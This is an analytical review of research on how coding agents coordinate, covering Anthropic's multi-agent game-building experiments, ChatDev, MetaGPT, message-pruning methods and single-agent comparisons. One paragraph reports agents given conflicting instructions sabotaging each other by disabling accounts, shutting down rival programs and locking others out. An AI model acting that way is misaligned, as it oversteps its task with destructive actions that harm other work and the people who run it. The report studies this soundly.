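The best evidence that coding agents coordinate by sending each other messages comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which tested several generations of Anthropic's models on the same task. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository.

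Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that each group of agents merged, and "code sharing", which is roughly how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the pull requests often conflicted and agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because agents stayed out of each other's files. Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, merged most of its pull requests while also working on shared code.

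Anthropic describes all of the games as bad, with confusing interfaces and poor speed. Merging therefore measures only how well the agents avoided blocking each other. The experiment did not include a single agent building the same game for comparison. Changing the instructions to assign roles or appoint a chief executive made little difference.

Another experiment gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model, the agents assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that kept shutting down the other agents' programs. The agents reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force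 or never settled. Some of the stronger models' agents locked the others out first and negotiated afterward.

Models have improved less evenly at sharing information. Anthropic also had groups of four agents make decisions, such as whom to hire, with the facts that pointed to the right choice split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Better results on merging may therefore come from models learning to divide up files, which depends less on understanding what a teammate knows.

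Agents can also do useful work together when they barely depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share their findings on a forum. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings came from parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both would have found more than running either alone.

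### Tasks chosen to collide

The benchmarks measure what happens when two pieces of work clash, so they use tasks selected for such clashes. ParallACT keeps a contradictory pair of requests only if mechanically merging their reference solutions fails, and a complementary pair only if neither solution passes the joint test alone. Its success rates therefore don't measure how often agents get in each other's way in an ordinary project.

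Xia and colleagues looked for naturally occurring clashes in 417 pairs of Django pull requests that had edited a common file. An agent solved each request separately, and they tested the combined result. In 834 runs, only one combination broke something that had worked before. Their first count was much higher because of a grading error. They had tested each edit alone on its own tests but the combined code on both edits' tests, so faults already present in one edit looked like clashes.

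One in 834 is probably too low for agents working in parallel, because human developers had already reviewed and merged all of these changes and may have resolved any incompatibility. Xia and colleagues also kept only pairs whose human-written changes merged cleanly, and in one typical batch, about 36 percent of candidates did not. Estimating a realistic rate would require records of agents' work before anyone reviewed it.

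Clashes do occur in normal team runs. When Lyu and colleagues had subagents build a whole program with GPT-6.1 Sol, one subagent called another's module with an argument it didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the problem. CooperBench and ParallACT leave out this kind of repair. They grade the merged edits immediately, with only a small model to help with conflicts. In 58 percent of the failures on ParallACT's contradictory tasks, each agent's edits passed that agent's own tests. A capable agent given both edits and both sets of tests might fix many of these failures, but neither benchmark measures what that would cost.

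Most of the tests also use two agents. The exceptions are CooperBench's small trial with three and four, and Anthropic's groups of up to 80, though Cursor, which makes a code editor, has counted conflicts among larger groups. Most tasks are short. Splitting the work on a 52-line feature saves little time, so these tests can't show whether a slower single agent would be worse on a job that takes days.

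## Do fixed roles and workflows reduce the waste?

In the previous section's tests, the agents had to decide for themselves what to write to each other and when. The virtual software companies of 2023 give agents much less freedom because their designers set the roles, the order of work and the form of each handoff in advance. The agents mostly take turns, so they rarely edit the same code at the same time.

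### How ChatDev passes work along

A ChatDev user types a short request for a program, such as the board game Gomoku. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into three phases: design, coding and testing. In the coding phase, agents write the program and then fill in unfinished parts. Testing consists of a code review, in which agents read the program, and a system test, in which they run it.

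Each subtask involves only two agents, an instructor that gives directions and an assistant that carries them out. In code review, for example, a reviewer points out a fault and a programmer sends back corrected code. The exchange ends when revisions stop changing the code, or after ten rounds. An initial prompt gives each agent its role, the goal and the conditions for stopping. It also guards against common faults in these dialogues, such as agents swapping roles or repeating each other's instructions.

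Both agents keep the whole dialogue in context during a phase, but the next phase receives only the solutions. Suppose each agent writes 500 tokens a round for ten rounds, and they settle on a 1,000-token design. The dialogue totals 10,000 tokens, so passing on only the design makes every later call 9,000 tokens shorter. But the later agents don't learn why the first two rejected an alternative, so they may propose it again.

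When instructions are vague, ChatDev's assistant can also ask the instructor for details, such as the exact name of an outside library, before answering. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination" because models tend to invent missing details. The assistant asks about one issue at a time, which adds messages but is meant to avoid wasted revisions.

### How MetaGPT replaces chat with documents

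Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) argue in *MetaGPT* that free conversation between agents distorts information, as in a game of telephone, and wastes tokens on small talk. Their system follows standard operating procedures, the written routines companies use to define who produces what.

A product manager agent turns the request into a requirements document with user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of what a user wants to do. An architect turns this document into a list of files, data structures and interface definitions, which specify how the parts of the program call each other. A project manager splits the design into tasks, usually one per file. Engineers write the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests.

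The agents publish their documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them to particular teammates. Each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs and starts work once all of them have arrived. The architect, for instance, subscribes to the requirements document but has little need for test reports.

MetaGPT's engineer also writes and runs tests on its own code. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its earlier attempts, then revises the code. It stops when the tests pass or after three retries. Hong and colleagues added this step because earlier versions of the system missed errors when agents only read the code.

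| Device | Cost it should cut | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents per subtask, in a fixed order (ChatDev) | Messages among many agents, conflicting edits | Time, since agents wait for each other |
| Passing on solutions only (ChatDev) | History that later agents would reread | Lost reasons for earlier decisions |
| Asking before answering (ChatDev) | Revisions caused by vague instructions | Extra messages |
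| Documents in a set format (MetaGPT) | Chat, and details lost in retelling | Tokens to write the documents |
| Message pool with subscriptions (MetaGPT) | Questions to teammates, irrelevant reading | Missing information if a role subscribes to too little |
| Running tests on the code (both) | Repairs by people afterward | Extra attempts |

### The original results

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev with GPT-3.5 on the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), a set of 1,200 short program descriptions. They compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. The figures for tokens per line are calculated from the other rows.

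| Average per task | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without placeholder code | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| Programs that compile and run | 36% | 41% | 88% |
| Tokens | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
| Lines of code | 70 | 153 | 144 |
| Tokens per line | 102 | 191 | 159 |
| Time in seconds | 16 | 154 | 148 |

ChatDev used more than three times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer, and more than twice as many of its programs ran. This doesn't show that a team was necessary, because GPT-Engineer couldn't revise its work. A fairer comparison would have been a single agent that could run and correct its program using the same 23,000 tokens as ChatDev. MetaGPT used four times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and did only slightly better.

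Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on SoftwareDev, their own set of 70 tasks such as small games and data tools. They compared it with ChatDev on seven of these tasks, picked at random. People scored each program from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless).

| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running tests | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
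| Lines of code | 78 | 195 | 251 |
| Tokens per line | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |
| Corrections by a person | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |

MetaGPT used 62 percent more tokens per task than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues emphasize that it used half as many tokens per line of code, but that figure is low because its programs were three times as long. Extra lines benefit the user only if they do something useful. The score and the number of corrections are better evidence that the longer programs were worth the tokens, though seven tasks are very few.

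MetaGPT used more tokens per task than ChatDev in both evaluations, by 28 percent in Qian and colleagues' test. So replacing chat with documents did not reduce token use in either test, whatever its effect on quality.

### Why the two papers disagree

Qian and colleagues report that 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran and only 41 percent of MetaGPT's, while Hong and colleagues put MetaGPT far ahead. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, blames differences in benchmarks, metrics and evaluation criteria, and points out that the field has no standard way to settle such contradictions. (Meiklejohn's post attributes the 41 percent to MetaGPT's paper, but it comes from ChatDev's.)

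Hong and colleagues score each of seven tasks from 1 to 4, where 2 means that the program runs, so the share of tasks scoring at least 2 can be roughly compared with the percentages from the other test. ChatDev got at least a 2 on five tasks, or 71 percent, which is not far from the 88 percent in its own paper. MetaGPT got at least a 3 on all seven, so most of the contradiction is about MetaGPT, at 41 percent in one test and 100 percent in the other.

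The choice of model probably explains much of that gap. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, whereas MetaGPT's best results come from GPT-4. When Hong and colleagues switched MetaGPT to GPT-3.5 on five tasks, its score fell from 3.8 to 2.8. With DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open-weight model, it fell to 1.4. A workflow built on documents may suffer more from a weak model because mistakes in the requirements carry over into the design and then the code. The tasks also differed, and each team ran the other's system.

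Neither measure tests whether a program does what the user asked. Cemri and colleagues checked that on a different set of small programs and found that ChatDev succeeded on 25 percent.

### What a "role" adds

The word "role" can mean at least three things: a persona described in the prompt, such as "you are a careful reviewer"; access to different tools or information; and a checkpoint that work has to pass before the next stage. ChatDev and MetaGPT combine all three, and so do most comparisons of teams with and without roles.

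The best evidence for personas comes from ChatDev. Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents' prompts but kept the phases and the two-agent dialogues. They also removed the rule about asking for details, and stopped the process early at different points. "Quality" in the table is the product of their scores for completeness, executability and similarity to the request.

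| Version of ChatDev | Programs without placeholder code | Programs that run | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after writing the code | 41% | 77% | 0.251 |
| Stop after filling in unfinished parts | 63% | 74% | 0.369 |
| Stop after code review | 58% | 81% | 0.372 |
| Full process, including the system test | 56% | 88% | 0.395 |
| Full process without asking for details | 47% | 84% | 0.309 |
| Full process without role descriptions | 54% | 58% | 0.221 |

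Removing the role descriptions hurt the results most. Qian and colleagues conclude from the dialogues that a programmer described as preferring graphical interfaces builds them, while one without that description writes plain command-line programs. A reviewer without a role description gives vaguer feedback. The descriptions evidently helped GPT-3.5, but a single agent's prompt could include them too. The experiment shows that it helps to tell a model what kind of work the user wants, but it doesn't test whether separate agents should do that work.

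Evidence from newer models gives less support to personas. Assigning roles made little difference when Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game. Wu and colleagues' design, which used specialist roles, practically tied with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent. Anthropic has also cut Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, by more than 80 percent for its newer models, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). The cut is only indirect evidence because a system prompt contains much more than a persona.

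Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT's roles by adding them one at a time, on two tasks.

| Agents | Lines of code | Cost | Corrections by a person | Score from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
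| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The engineer alone failed completely, while the full team got a perfect score and cost 51 percent more. But the experiment used only two tasks, so a half-point difference in the average score is one point on one program. Each added agent also brought a new persona, a new document and a new stage at once. The architect, for example, supplies a list of files and interface definitions, which could help an engineer regardless of who wrote them. The experiment didn't test an engineer that writes the requirements and design itself before coding.

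Giving agents different tools or information is a better reason to separate them than giving them different personas, because a persona can't supply either. In an example from Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a developer adding a feature to a large project keeps running into side tasks, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can do these without filling the main agent's context.

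Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend a second agent when working separately would change its judgment. A reviewer, for example, should get the finished change without the history of compromises behind it. Yan's experience with Devin's reviewer supports this. The evidence comes from company experience and teaching material, not controlled comparisons.

The evidence is strongest for checkpoints, especially those that run the code. When MetaGPT ran tests, its programs needed 0.83 corrections per task instead of 2.25. Running tests also raised its pass rate on two benchmarks of short programming exercises, by 4.2 points to 85.9 percent on HumanEval and by 5.4 points to 87.7 percent on MBPP.

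Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT's 85.9 percent with the 67 percent that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone, a difference of 19 points. When they called GPT-4 directly, it scored 72.4 percent, or 81.2 percent when a script extracted the code from its replies. Without running tests, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7 percent. On this benchmark, almost all of its gain over a single call with code extraction therefore came from running the code rather than from the roles and documents. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate experiments, and the benchmark's short functions leave little for an architect to design.

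ChatDev's code review, in which agents only read the code, raised the share of runnable programs from 74 to 81 percent but left more placeholder code, so the quality score hardly changed. The system test that followed raised the share to 88 percent. When Salim and colleagues measured ChatDev with GPT-5, code review used 59 percent of the tokens. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that the stage that uses the most tokens adds little to code quality.

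Many of the faults that ChatDev's agents discussed didn't need a conversation. The most common issue in code review, at 35 percent, was a function the programmer had not written yet. In the system test, 46 percent of the errors came from a module Python couldn't find. A harness can find both automatically and send the error message to the agent that wrote the code. MetaGPT's engineer already runs its own tests this way, so a checkpoint doesn't require a separate agent.

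### One agent playing every role

If all the agents in a workflow run on the same model, a single agent can simulate them by taking each role in turn in one long conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls such a workflow homogeneous. It describes a workflow as a directed graph, in which each node is an agent and each edge passes output from one agent to another. In a homogeneous workflow, the agents differ only in their prompts, tools and places in the graph. ChatDev and MetaGPT were both homogeneous as originally tested.

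The harness gives a single agent the product manager's instructions, then the architect's, then the engineer's, each as a new turn. The agent already has every earlier document in its context and, unlike separate agents with different prompts, can read the earlier turns from the cache.

Suppose a workflow has five roles that make one call each. Every role needs 10,000 tokens of project material, 2,000 tokens of its own instructions and all the earlier roles' documents, which are 3,000 tokens each. The costs below use the Claude Fable 5.2 prices from earlier in the report and assume that each separate agent's prompt starts with its role instructions.

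| | Five separate agents | One agent in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Of these, read from the cache | 0 | 78,000 |
| Input cost | $0.72 | $0.34 |
| Cost of writing the five documents | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Total | $1.32 | $0.94 |

The single agent reads more because it keeps the instructions for every previous role. Its input still costs less than half as much, because it stores each document once and then rereads it at a fortieth of the normal price. Putting the project material at the start of all five separate prompts would lower their input cost to about $0.51, which is still more than the single agent's.

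Reusing stored computation doesn't work if the roles use different models, because one model can't use another's. Putting every role in one conversation also removes the separation that helps a reviewer. A sensible compromise would be to put planning, design and coding in one conversation and give the finished code to a reviewer in a new one.

### Fixed steps without a team

A workflow can also keep its fixed order and drop the agents. *Agentless* (2024) fixes software issues in three steps. It finds the code that needs to change, writes a repair, and checks the result. The model never chooses what to do next and uses no complex tools. Agentless solved 96 of the 300 issues (32 percent) in SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same benchmark as SWE-bench Verified. It cost $0.70 per issue and beat every open-source software agent of the time. OpenAI used the method to show how well GPT-4o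 and its o1 models could code.

Agentless avoids almost all communication overhead because each step passes its result directly to the next and no agent writes a message. It also shows how much of a workflow's benefit can come from a sensible order of steps. But the model can't go back in a fixed order, so if the first step picks the wrong file, the repair step can't look elsewhere.

That restriction made sense in 2024, when models often got lost if they had to plan their own work. In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that it now does more harm than good. They say the prompts, tools and memory rules that a harness fixes in advance help weaker models but limit the strongest ones. Their own harness has a prompt of about 200 words and no workflow. It gives the model a command line, control over its own context and a meter, and leaves other decisions to it. They report that it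 was better, cheaper and faster across five domains and three families of frontier models. They tested harnesses for general-purpose agents, not teams with roles, but a chain like ChatDev's fixes even more in advance.

*Co-Saving* (2025) keeps the team but tries to limit the resources it uses. ChatDev's dialogues run until the code stops changing or they reach the round limit, regardless of how many tokens they use. Co-Saving records task runs as graphs and searches the successful ones for shortcuts, which connect an early state of the work to a later one. For instance, if earlier teams needed five rounds of review to turn a rough calculator into a good one, a shortcut could let a new team make the same improvements in one step. An "emergency factor" controls the use of shortcuts as the run progresses, and a forced stop prevents the team from exhausting its resources.

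On the SRDD tasks, Co-Saving was more efficient and produced better solutions than the single-agent and multi-agent systems it was compared with. But SRDD suits this method well because it has 30 descriptions in each of 40 narrow categories, so a new task often resembles an earlier one. A bug in a large existing project may have no close precedent, so there may be no shortcut to take. The savings also come from skipping rounds of conversation that a workflow with fewer rounds would not have had.

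### The advice to fold subagents back in

Some agent builders now recommend merging specialists into a single agent. Neubig made this case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* when GPT-4o was still a leading model. Neubig works on OpenHands, which relies on one generalist agent, and so has a stake in the argument.

Neubig's example is CodeR, which fixes software issues with five agents: a manager, one that reproduces the error, one that locates it, an editor and a verifier. They all run on the same model but have different prompts and tools. The structure fails when a job doesn't match it. For example, the verifier can't search for related files when it needs them to check its answer, because only the locating agent has the search tools. The locating agent may also pass on a summary that leaves out something the editor needs. Someone also has to maintain five prompts or programs instead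 of one.

Neubig instead proposes giving one agent all the tools and instructions. General tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web replace most specialized ones. The prompts are harder to combine, because joining ten agents' prompts makes every call longer and can distract the model, although caching reduces the cost. Neubig suggests that retrieving only the relevant instructions might solve this. Neubig considers teams the right choice when agents work for different people or one of them has privileged information.

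Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes a developed form of that retrieval. The agent starts with short descriptions of its tools and its skills, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of task, and loads the full text only when needed. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, one agent with skills often produced better results than a team of subagents or one huge prompt, and often at lower cost and with less delay. One customer measured the single agent at roughly twice the speed of its multi-agent system.

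The article also explains why companies end up with so many roles. Each department builds its own subagent and a central team adds an orchestrator, so the system copies the organization chart. The subagents overlap, and details get lost in handoffs between them. Each department tests only its own part, so no one measures the final result. ChatDev and MetaGPT deliberately copied the organization of a software company, and Anthropic's criticism applies to them too.

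These are business systems such as customer service agents, not coding teams. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and it uses the article to promote its own migration tools. It still sees a use for subagents when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterward, or when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. According to KIberblick, Anthropic says tool choice suffers once the prompt contains 30 to 50 tool definitions.

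Anthropic recommends that teams splitting work among agents divide it by the context each agent needs instead of by subject. A separate agent suits an independent line of research, a component with a clean interface, or a check that deliberately starts without prior knowledge. Splitting one feature among a planner, a coder and a tester goes against this advice, because all three need nearly the same information.

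KIberblick also describes Anthropic's suggested way to make the change. A team should start with about ten sample tasks that have known good answers. It should then merge, one at a time, the specialists that wait for each other's results or use the same data, and repeat the sample tasks after every merge. Each task needs several runs, since in one example a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

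Merging agents can remove a useful step along with the overhead. In one customer support system, the merged agent was faster, but it answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. The handoff had guaranteed that the system looked up the date. A single agent's harness can provide the same guarantee by requiring the lookup before the agent answers.

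## Can messages be cut without losing quality?

MetaGPT's designers chose by hand which documents each role reads. Other researchers automate that choice. They start with a team whose agents read most of what the others write, run it on sample tasks, and remove the messages that don't seem to help.

This research also describes a team as a graph of agents, in which a link puts one agent's output into another's prompt. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, separate links within a round of discussion from links that pass answers to the next round. They call a team's communication redundant if the team would do at least as well with fewer links.

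The first test used four GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Randomly removing 10 to 30 percent of the links between agents improved performance by up to 2.83 percent.

### How AgentPrune chooses which links to drop

AgentPrune, the method in *Cut the Crap*, replaces random removal with a short period of trial and error:

1. It gives every link a weight, which sets how likely the link is to appear in a trial version of the team.
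2. It draws several trial versions. If the links within a round form a loop, it removes one of them at random, because two agents can't each wait for the other's output.
3. It runs each version on a task and scores the answer, for example by running tests on the code.
4. It raises the weights of links that appeared in high-scoring versions.
5. After the trials, it deletes the lowest-weighted links in one pass. The team uses the smaller graph for all remaining work.

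Step 4 needs a workaround because no formula connects a single link to the final score. AgentPrune uses a policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, which estimates the best direction in which to change the weights as

(1/*M*) Σ *φ*(*G*ₖ) ∇ log *p*(*G*ₖ)

Here *M* is the number of trial versions, *φ*(*G*ₖ) is the score of version *k*, and *p*(*G*ₖ) is the probability of drawing that version under the current weights. The weights shift to make high-scoring versions more likely. AgentPrune also penalizes complicated weight patterns, so it favors graphs in which many agents read and write in similar ways.

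In a long conversation, the trials take up the first round or two. On a benchmark of many short questions, they take up the first five or ten, and the pruned team answers the rest.

AgentPrune's trials use tokens too. Suppose links account for 80 percent of a team's tokens, and AgentPrune deletes half the links after trying ten versions on each of ten tasks. The trials use as many tokens as 100 ordinary runs, and every later task uses 60 percent as many as an ordinary run. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the team breaks even after about 235 tasks. Pruning therefore suits a team that repeatedly does the same kind of small task.

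AgentPrune also requires more than three agents and a fairly dense set of links between them. Zhang and colleagues consider a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, too simple to prune. They classify ChatDev and MetaGPT as chains, so AgentPrune offers little benefit to the best-known role-based coding teams.

### Fewer tokens, smaller savings in dollars

Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to the frameworks AutoGen and GPTSwarm, each with five GPT-4 agents. The table shows their results on HumanEval, the only code benchmark they used.

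| Team | Score | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 85.41% | 492,273 | 130,196 | $8.83 |
| AutoGen, pruned | 86.65% | 315,105 | 139,714 | $7.34 |
| GPTSwarm | 84.49% | 2,736,136 | 1,004,616 | $57.49 |
| GPTSwarm, pruned | 84.96% | 745,617 | 745,926 | $29.80 |

The paper's headline token reduction of 28.1 to 72.8 percent counts only input tokens. The largest reduction was for GPTSwarm on HumanEval, where cost fell by 48 percent. AutoGen's input tokens fell by 36 percent but its cost fell by only 17 percent, because the pruned team produced slightly more output. With the same token counts, AutoGen's saving would be 11 percent at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, where output costs five times as much as uncached input instead of three.

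The effect of pruning on GPTSwarm's quality is uncertain because the paper's main comparison lists GPTSwarm's unpruned HumanEval score as 88.49 percent, not 84.49. If the higher figure is right, pruning lowered the score by 3.5 points instead of raising it by half a point.

Pruning can also limit the damage from a bad agent. When Zhang and colleagues tampered with agents' role prompts, a fully connected team's score on MMLU fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent. With AgentPrune, it fell from 84.7 to 83.9.

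### Removing agents and designing graphs for each task

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes agents as well as links. It first learns which agent contributes least in each round and drops it from that round only. It then resets the weights, learns them again and drops the weakest links. On average, it used 21.6 percent fewer input tokens and 18.4 percent fewer output tokens than AgentPrune. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) also removes both agents and links, but learns both removals together.

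AgentPrune uses one graph for a whole benchmark, while *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trains a small neural network to design a new graph for each task from descriptions of the task and the agents. When the task was to write a function that returns a string's length, it kept only two of five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer. The abstract reports up to 95.33 percent fewer tokens on HumanEval but doesn't name a baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, G-Designer used 13 percent fewer tokens than a fully connected team and 39 percent fewer than GPTSwarm, including its training.

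*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds the communication graph from ready-made groups of agents. A language model first proposes the groups, such as a debugging group with a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator. A trained model then picks groups one at a time and decides which to link. On MMLU and GSM8K, GoAgent used about 17 percent fewer tokens than the best earlier method. It scored 94.21 percent on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but the paper gives no token count for that test. GoAgent also can't create a new group if a task needs expertise outside the prepared set.

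### The missing comparison with one agent

All of these savings are relative to another team. Wang and colleagues also counted the tokens used by a single agent, so the table compares it directly with the teams. The single agent answered each HumanEval problem once, with a prompt to reason step by step, while the teams discussed each problem for up to four rounds. Token counts are in millions and include input and output for the whole benchmark.

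| Arrangement | Llama 3 8B: score | Tokens | Qwen2.5 72B: score | Tokens | DeepSeek-V3: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54.2% | 0.12 | 86.7% | 0.12 | 89.3% | 0.12 |
| Full team | 49.2% | 3.09 | 87.1% | 0.94 | 89.3% | 1.59 |
| AgentPrune | 51.7% | 1.97 | 86.7% | 0.60 | 90.9% | 0.86 |
| AgentDropout | 55.8% | 1.46 | 87.9% | 0.50 | 91.7% | 0.64 |

With DeepSeek-V3, AgentDropout used 60 percent fewer tokens than the full team but still more than five times as many as the single agent. The scores are consistent with a test of 121 problems, so AgentDropout solved three more problems than the single agent. With Llama 3, the full team used 25 times as many tokens as one agent and did worse.

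Heavy pruning mostly leaves a team close to the single agent's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised the removal rate from 20 to 80 percent, the Llama 3 team averaged 66.0 percent across six benchmarks and used 1.1 million tokens per benchmark. The full team averaged 65.7 percent with 5.7 million tokens, and the single agent averaged 65.6 percent with 0.18 million.

At the lower removal rate, choosing carefully what to remove did help. AgentDropout averaged 68.7 percent, compared with 66.7 when it removed agents at random and 66.1 when it removed links at random. Even the random versions scored slightly higher than the full team, which suggests that the full team sent many more messages than it needed.

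MetaGPT's results on the same benchmark suggest that a single agent able to run tests and correct its code might also have closed the three-problem gap with far fewer tokens.

### Shorter messages and fewer repeated ones

Some methods keep the links between agents and change what the agents send. *S²-MAD* (2025) applies to debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. It passes on only new viewpoints. Suppose five agents each write a 400-token answer, and four of them agree. If everyone reads everyone else's answer, the agents read 8,000 tokens of messages in the next round. If the four read only the dissenting answer and the dissenter reads one copy of the majority's, they read 2,000 in total.

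*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (Kar and Kumar, 2025) reviews this work and puts the saving from S²-MAD at up to 94.5 percent with minimal loss of accuracy. That figure is the best case, compared with ordinary debate, where agents constantly repeat each other. Coding agents that build different parts of a program have much less to repeat.

Optima trains agents to write more briefly and clearly. Kar and Kumar report that it saves up to 88.5 percent on mathematical reasoning tasks. Shorter messages reduce both what agents write and what they read, while deleting a link between agents reduces only what they read. For software, a model trained on mathematics may learn to leave out details that a programmer needs, such as the default value that the two agents in the Jinja task never agreed on.

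SupervisorAgent instead adds an agent that monitors the team and filters out inefficient steps. Kar and Kumar report a saving of about 29.5 percent with no loss of performance, but they don't name the task or the baseline. A supervisor can respond to waste that nobody predicted, such as two workers running the same search, and it needs no trial runs. But it has to read enough of the team's work to recognize the waste, so the total should include its own tokens.

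### What changes when the task is software

In the benchmarks behind most of these figures, every agent receives the whole question, so an agent that loses a link loses only a second opinion on something it could work out alone. When a team splits a software job, though, a message may be the only way for an agent to learn a fact, such as the date format in the CSV example. A method that learns from average scores could easily delete a link that matters on only one task in twenty.

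Cutting messages may also save less than expected. In the earlier example of four agents that each carry a copy of the shared code, messages account for under a quarter of the tokens the team reads.

Tests of pairs of coding agents give mixed results. Removing the messages in CooperBench would have caused little loss, but agents in ParallACT did far better on contradictory tasks once each had the other's request. Cutting messages would be safe only if the method kept information like those requests.

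Learning the weights is also harder for large projects. A short function can be scored in seconds, but a change to a large project needs a long run, and the cost varies between attempts. A few dozen trials may not be enough to show which links helped. AgentPrune, AgentDropout, G-Designer and GoAgent all use HumanEval as their only test of code, and its functions are short enough for one agent to write.

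### Choosing the arrangement from the code

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed specifically for software. The system first searches the project for relevant code and measures five things about it, including how many files are involved, how long the chains of dependencies are, and how often the code relies on parts of the project outside its own directory. Fixed thresholds on these measurements determine whether the system uses a single agent, one specialist, a team, or a longer process with several stages of research.

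This avoids one weakness of choosing from the request alone. A request to "implement" something may sound like work for a team but need only a few lines in one file.

The system also sets a budget in advance for each agent's tokens, time, tool calls and other resources, and the lead agent can't hand out more than it has. Agents exchange labeled pieces of work instead of full transcripts, and agents that can change files never run in parallel.

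To test how well their system chooses an arrangement, Talluri and colleagues had three annotators label 250 task descriptions with the arrangement they thought best. They used 100 of the descriptions to set the thresholds and the other 150 for testing. The system disagreed with the labels 8.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for a method that looks for keywords in the request. The annotators assigned 38 percent of the tasks to a single agent and another 29 percent to one specialist, so they considered a full team unnecessary for about two thirds of the tasks.

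These error rates call for caution because neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 150, and the reported margins of error are about as narrow as a sample of 500 would give. The labels also record what people expected to work, and nobody ran each task under all four arrangements to see which produced the best code for the fewest tokens.

Talluri and colleagues did not evaluate their system on real repositories. They used a stand-in test system that leaves out running commands in a project. Their system solved four of ten synthetic issues, at about 6,000 tokens each. They compare this with 50,000 to 120,000 tokens for an unrestricted single agent, but Claude Code used about 803,000 tokens per task on real SWE-bench Verified issues. Tasks that take 6,000 tokens involve almost none of the searching and rereading that make up a real run. Talluri and colleagues leave full tests on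 SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to later work, citing the risk that models have already seen the answers and the roughly 220 GPU-hours needed.

They also summarize two other systems that choose an arrangement for coding tasks. MasRouter uses the text of the request to choose the form of collaboration, the roles and the models, and it reduced overhead by 52 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. AgentConductor trains a lead agent to build denser or sparser teams depending on difficulty, and its code passed tests 14.6 percent more often than code from the best fixed arrangement. AgentConductor was designed for competition problems, which have a complete written specification and no existing project to search.

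## How do large groups of coding agents work without constant conversation?

Most of the experiments so far used only a few agents, but the code editor company Cursor has run hundreds on one project for days. Letting 300 agents all message each other would create 44,850 channels, and messages helped little even in the pairs that Mediratta and colleagues tested. Cursor's designs therefore move most coordination into the code repository, shared documents and rules about who decides what.

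### Twenty agents and one lock

In Cursor's first design, agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness required an agent to hold a lock on the file while changing it.

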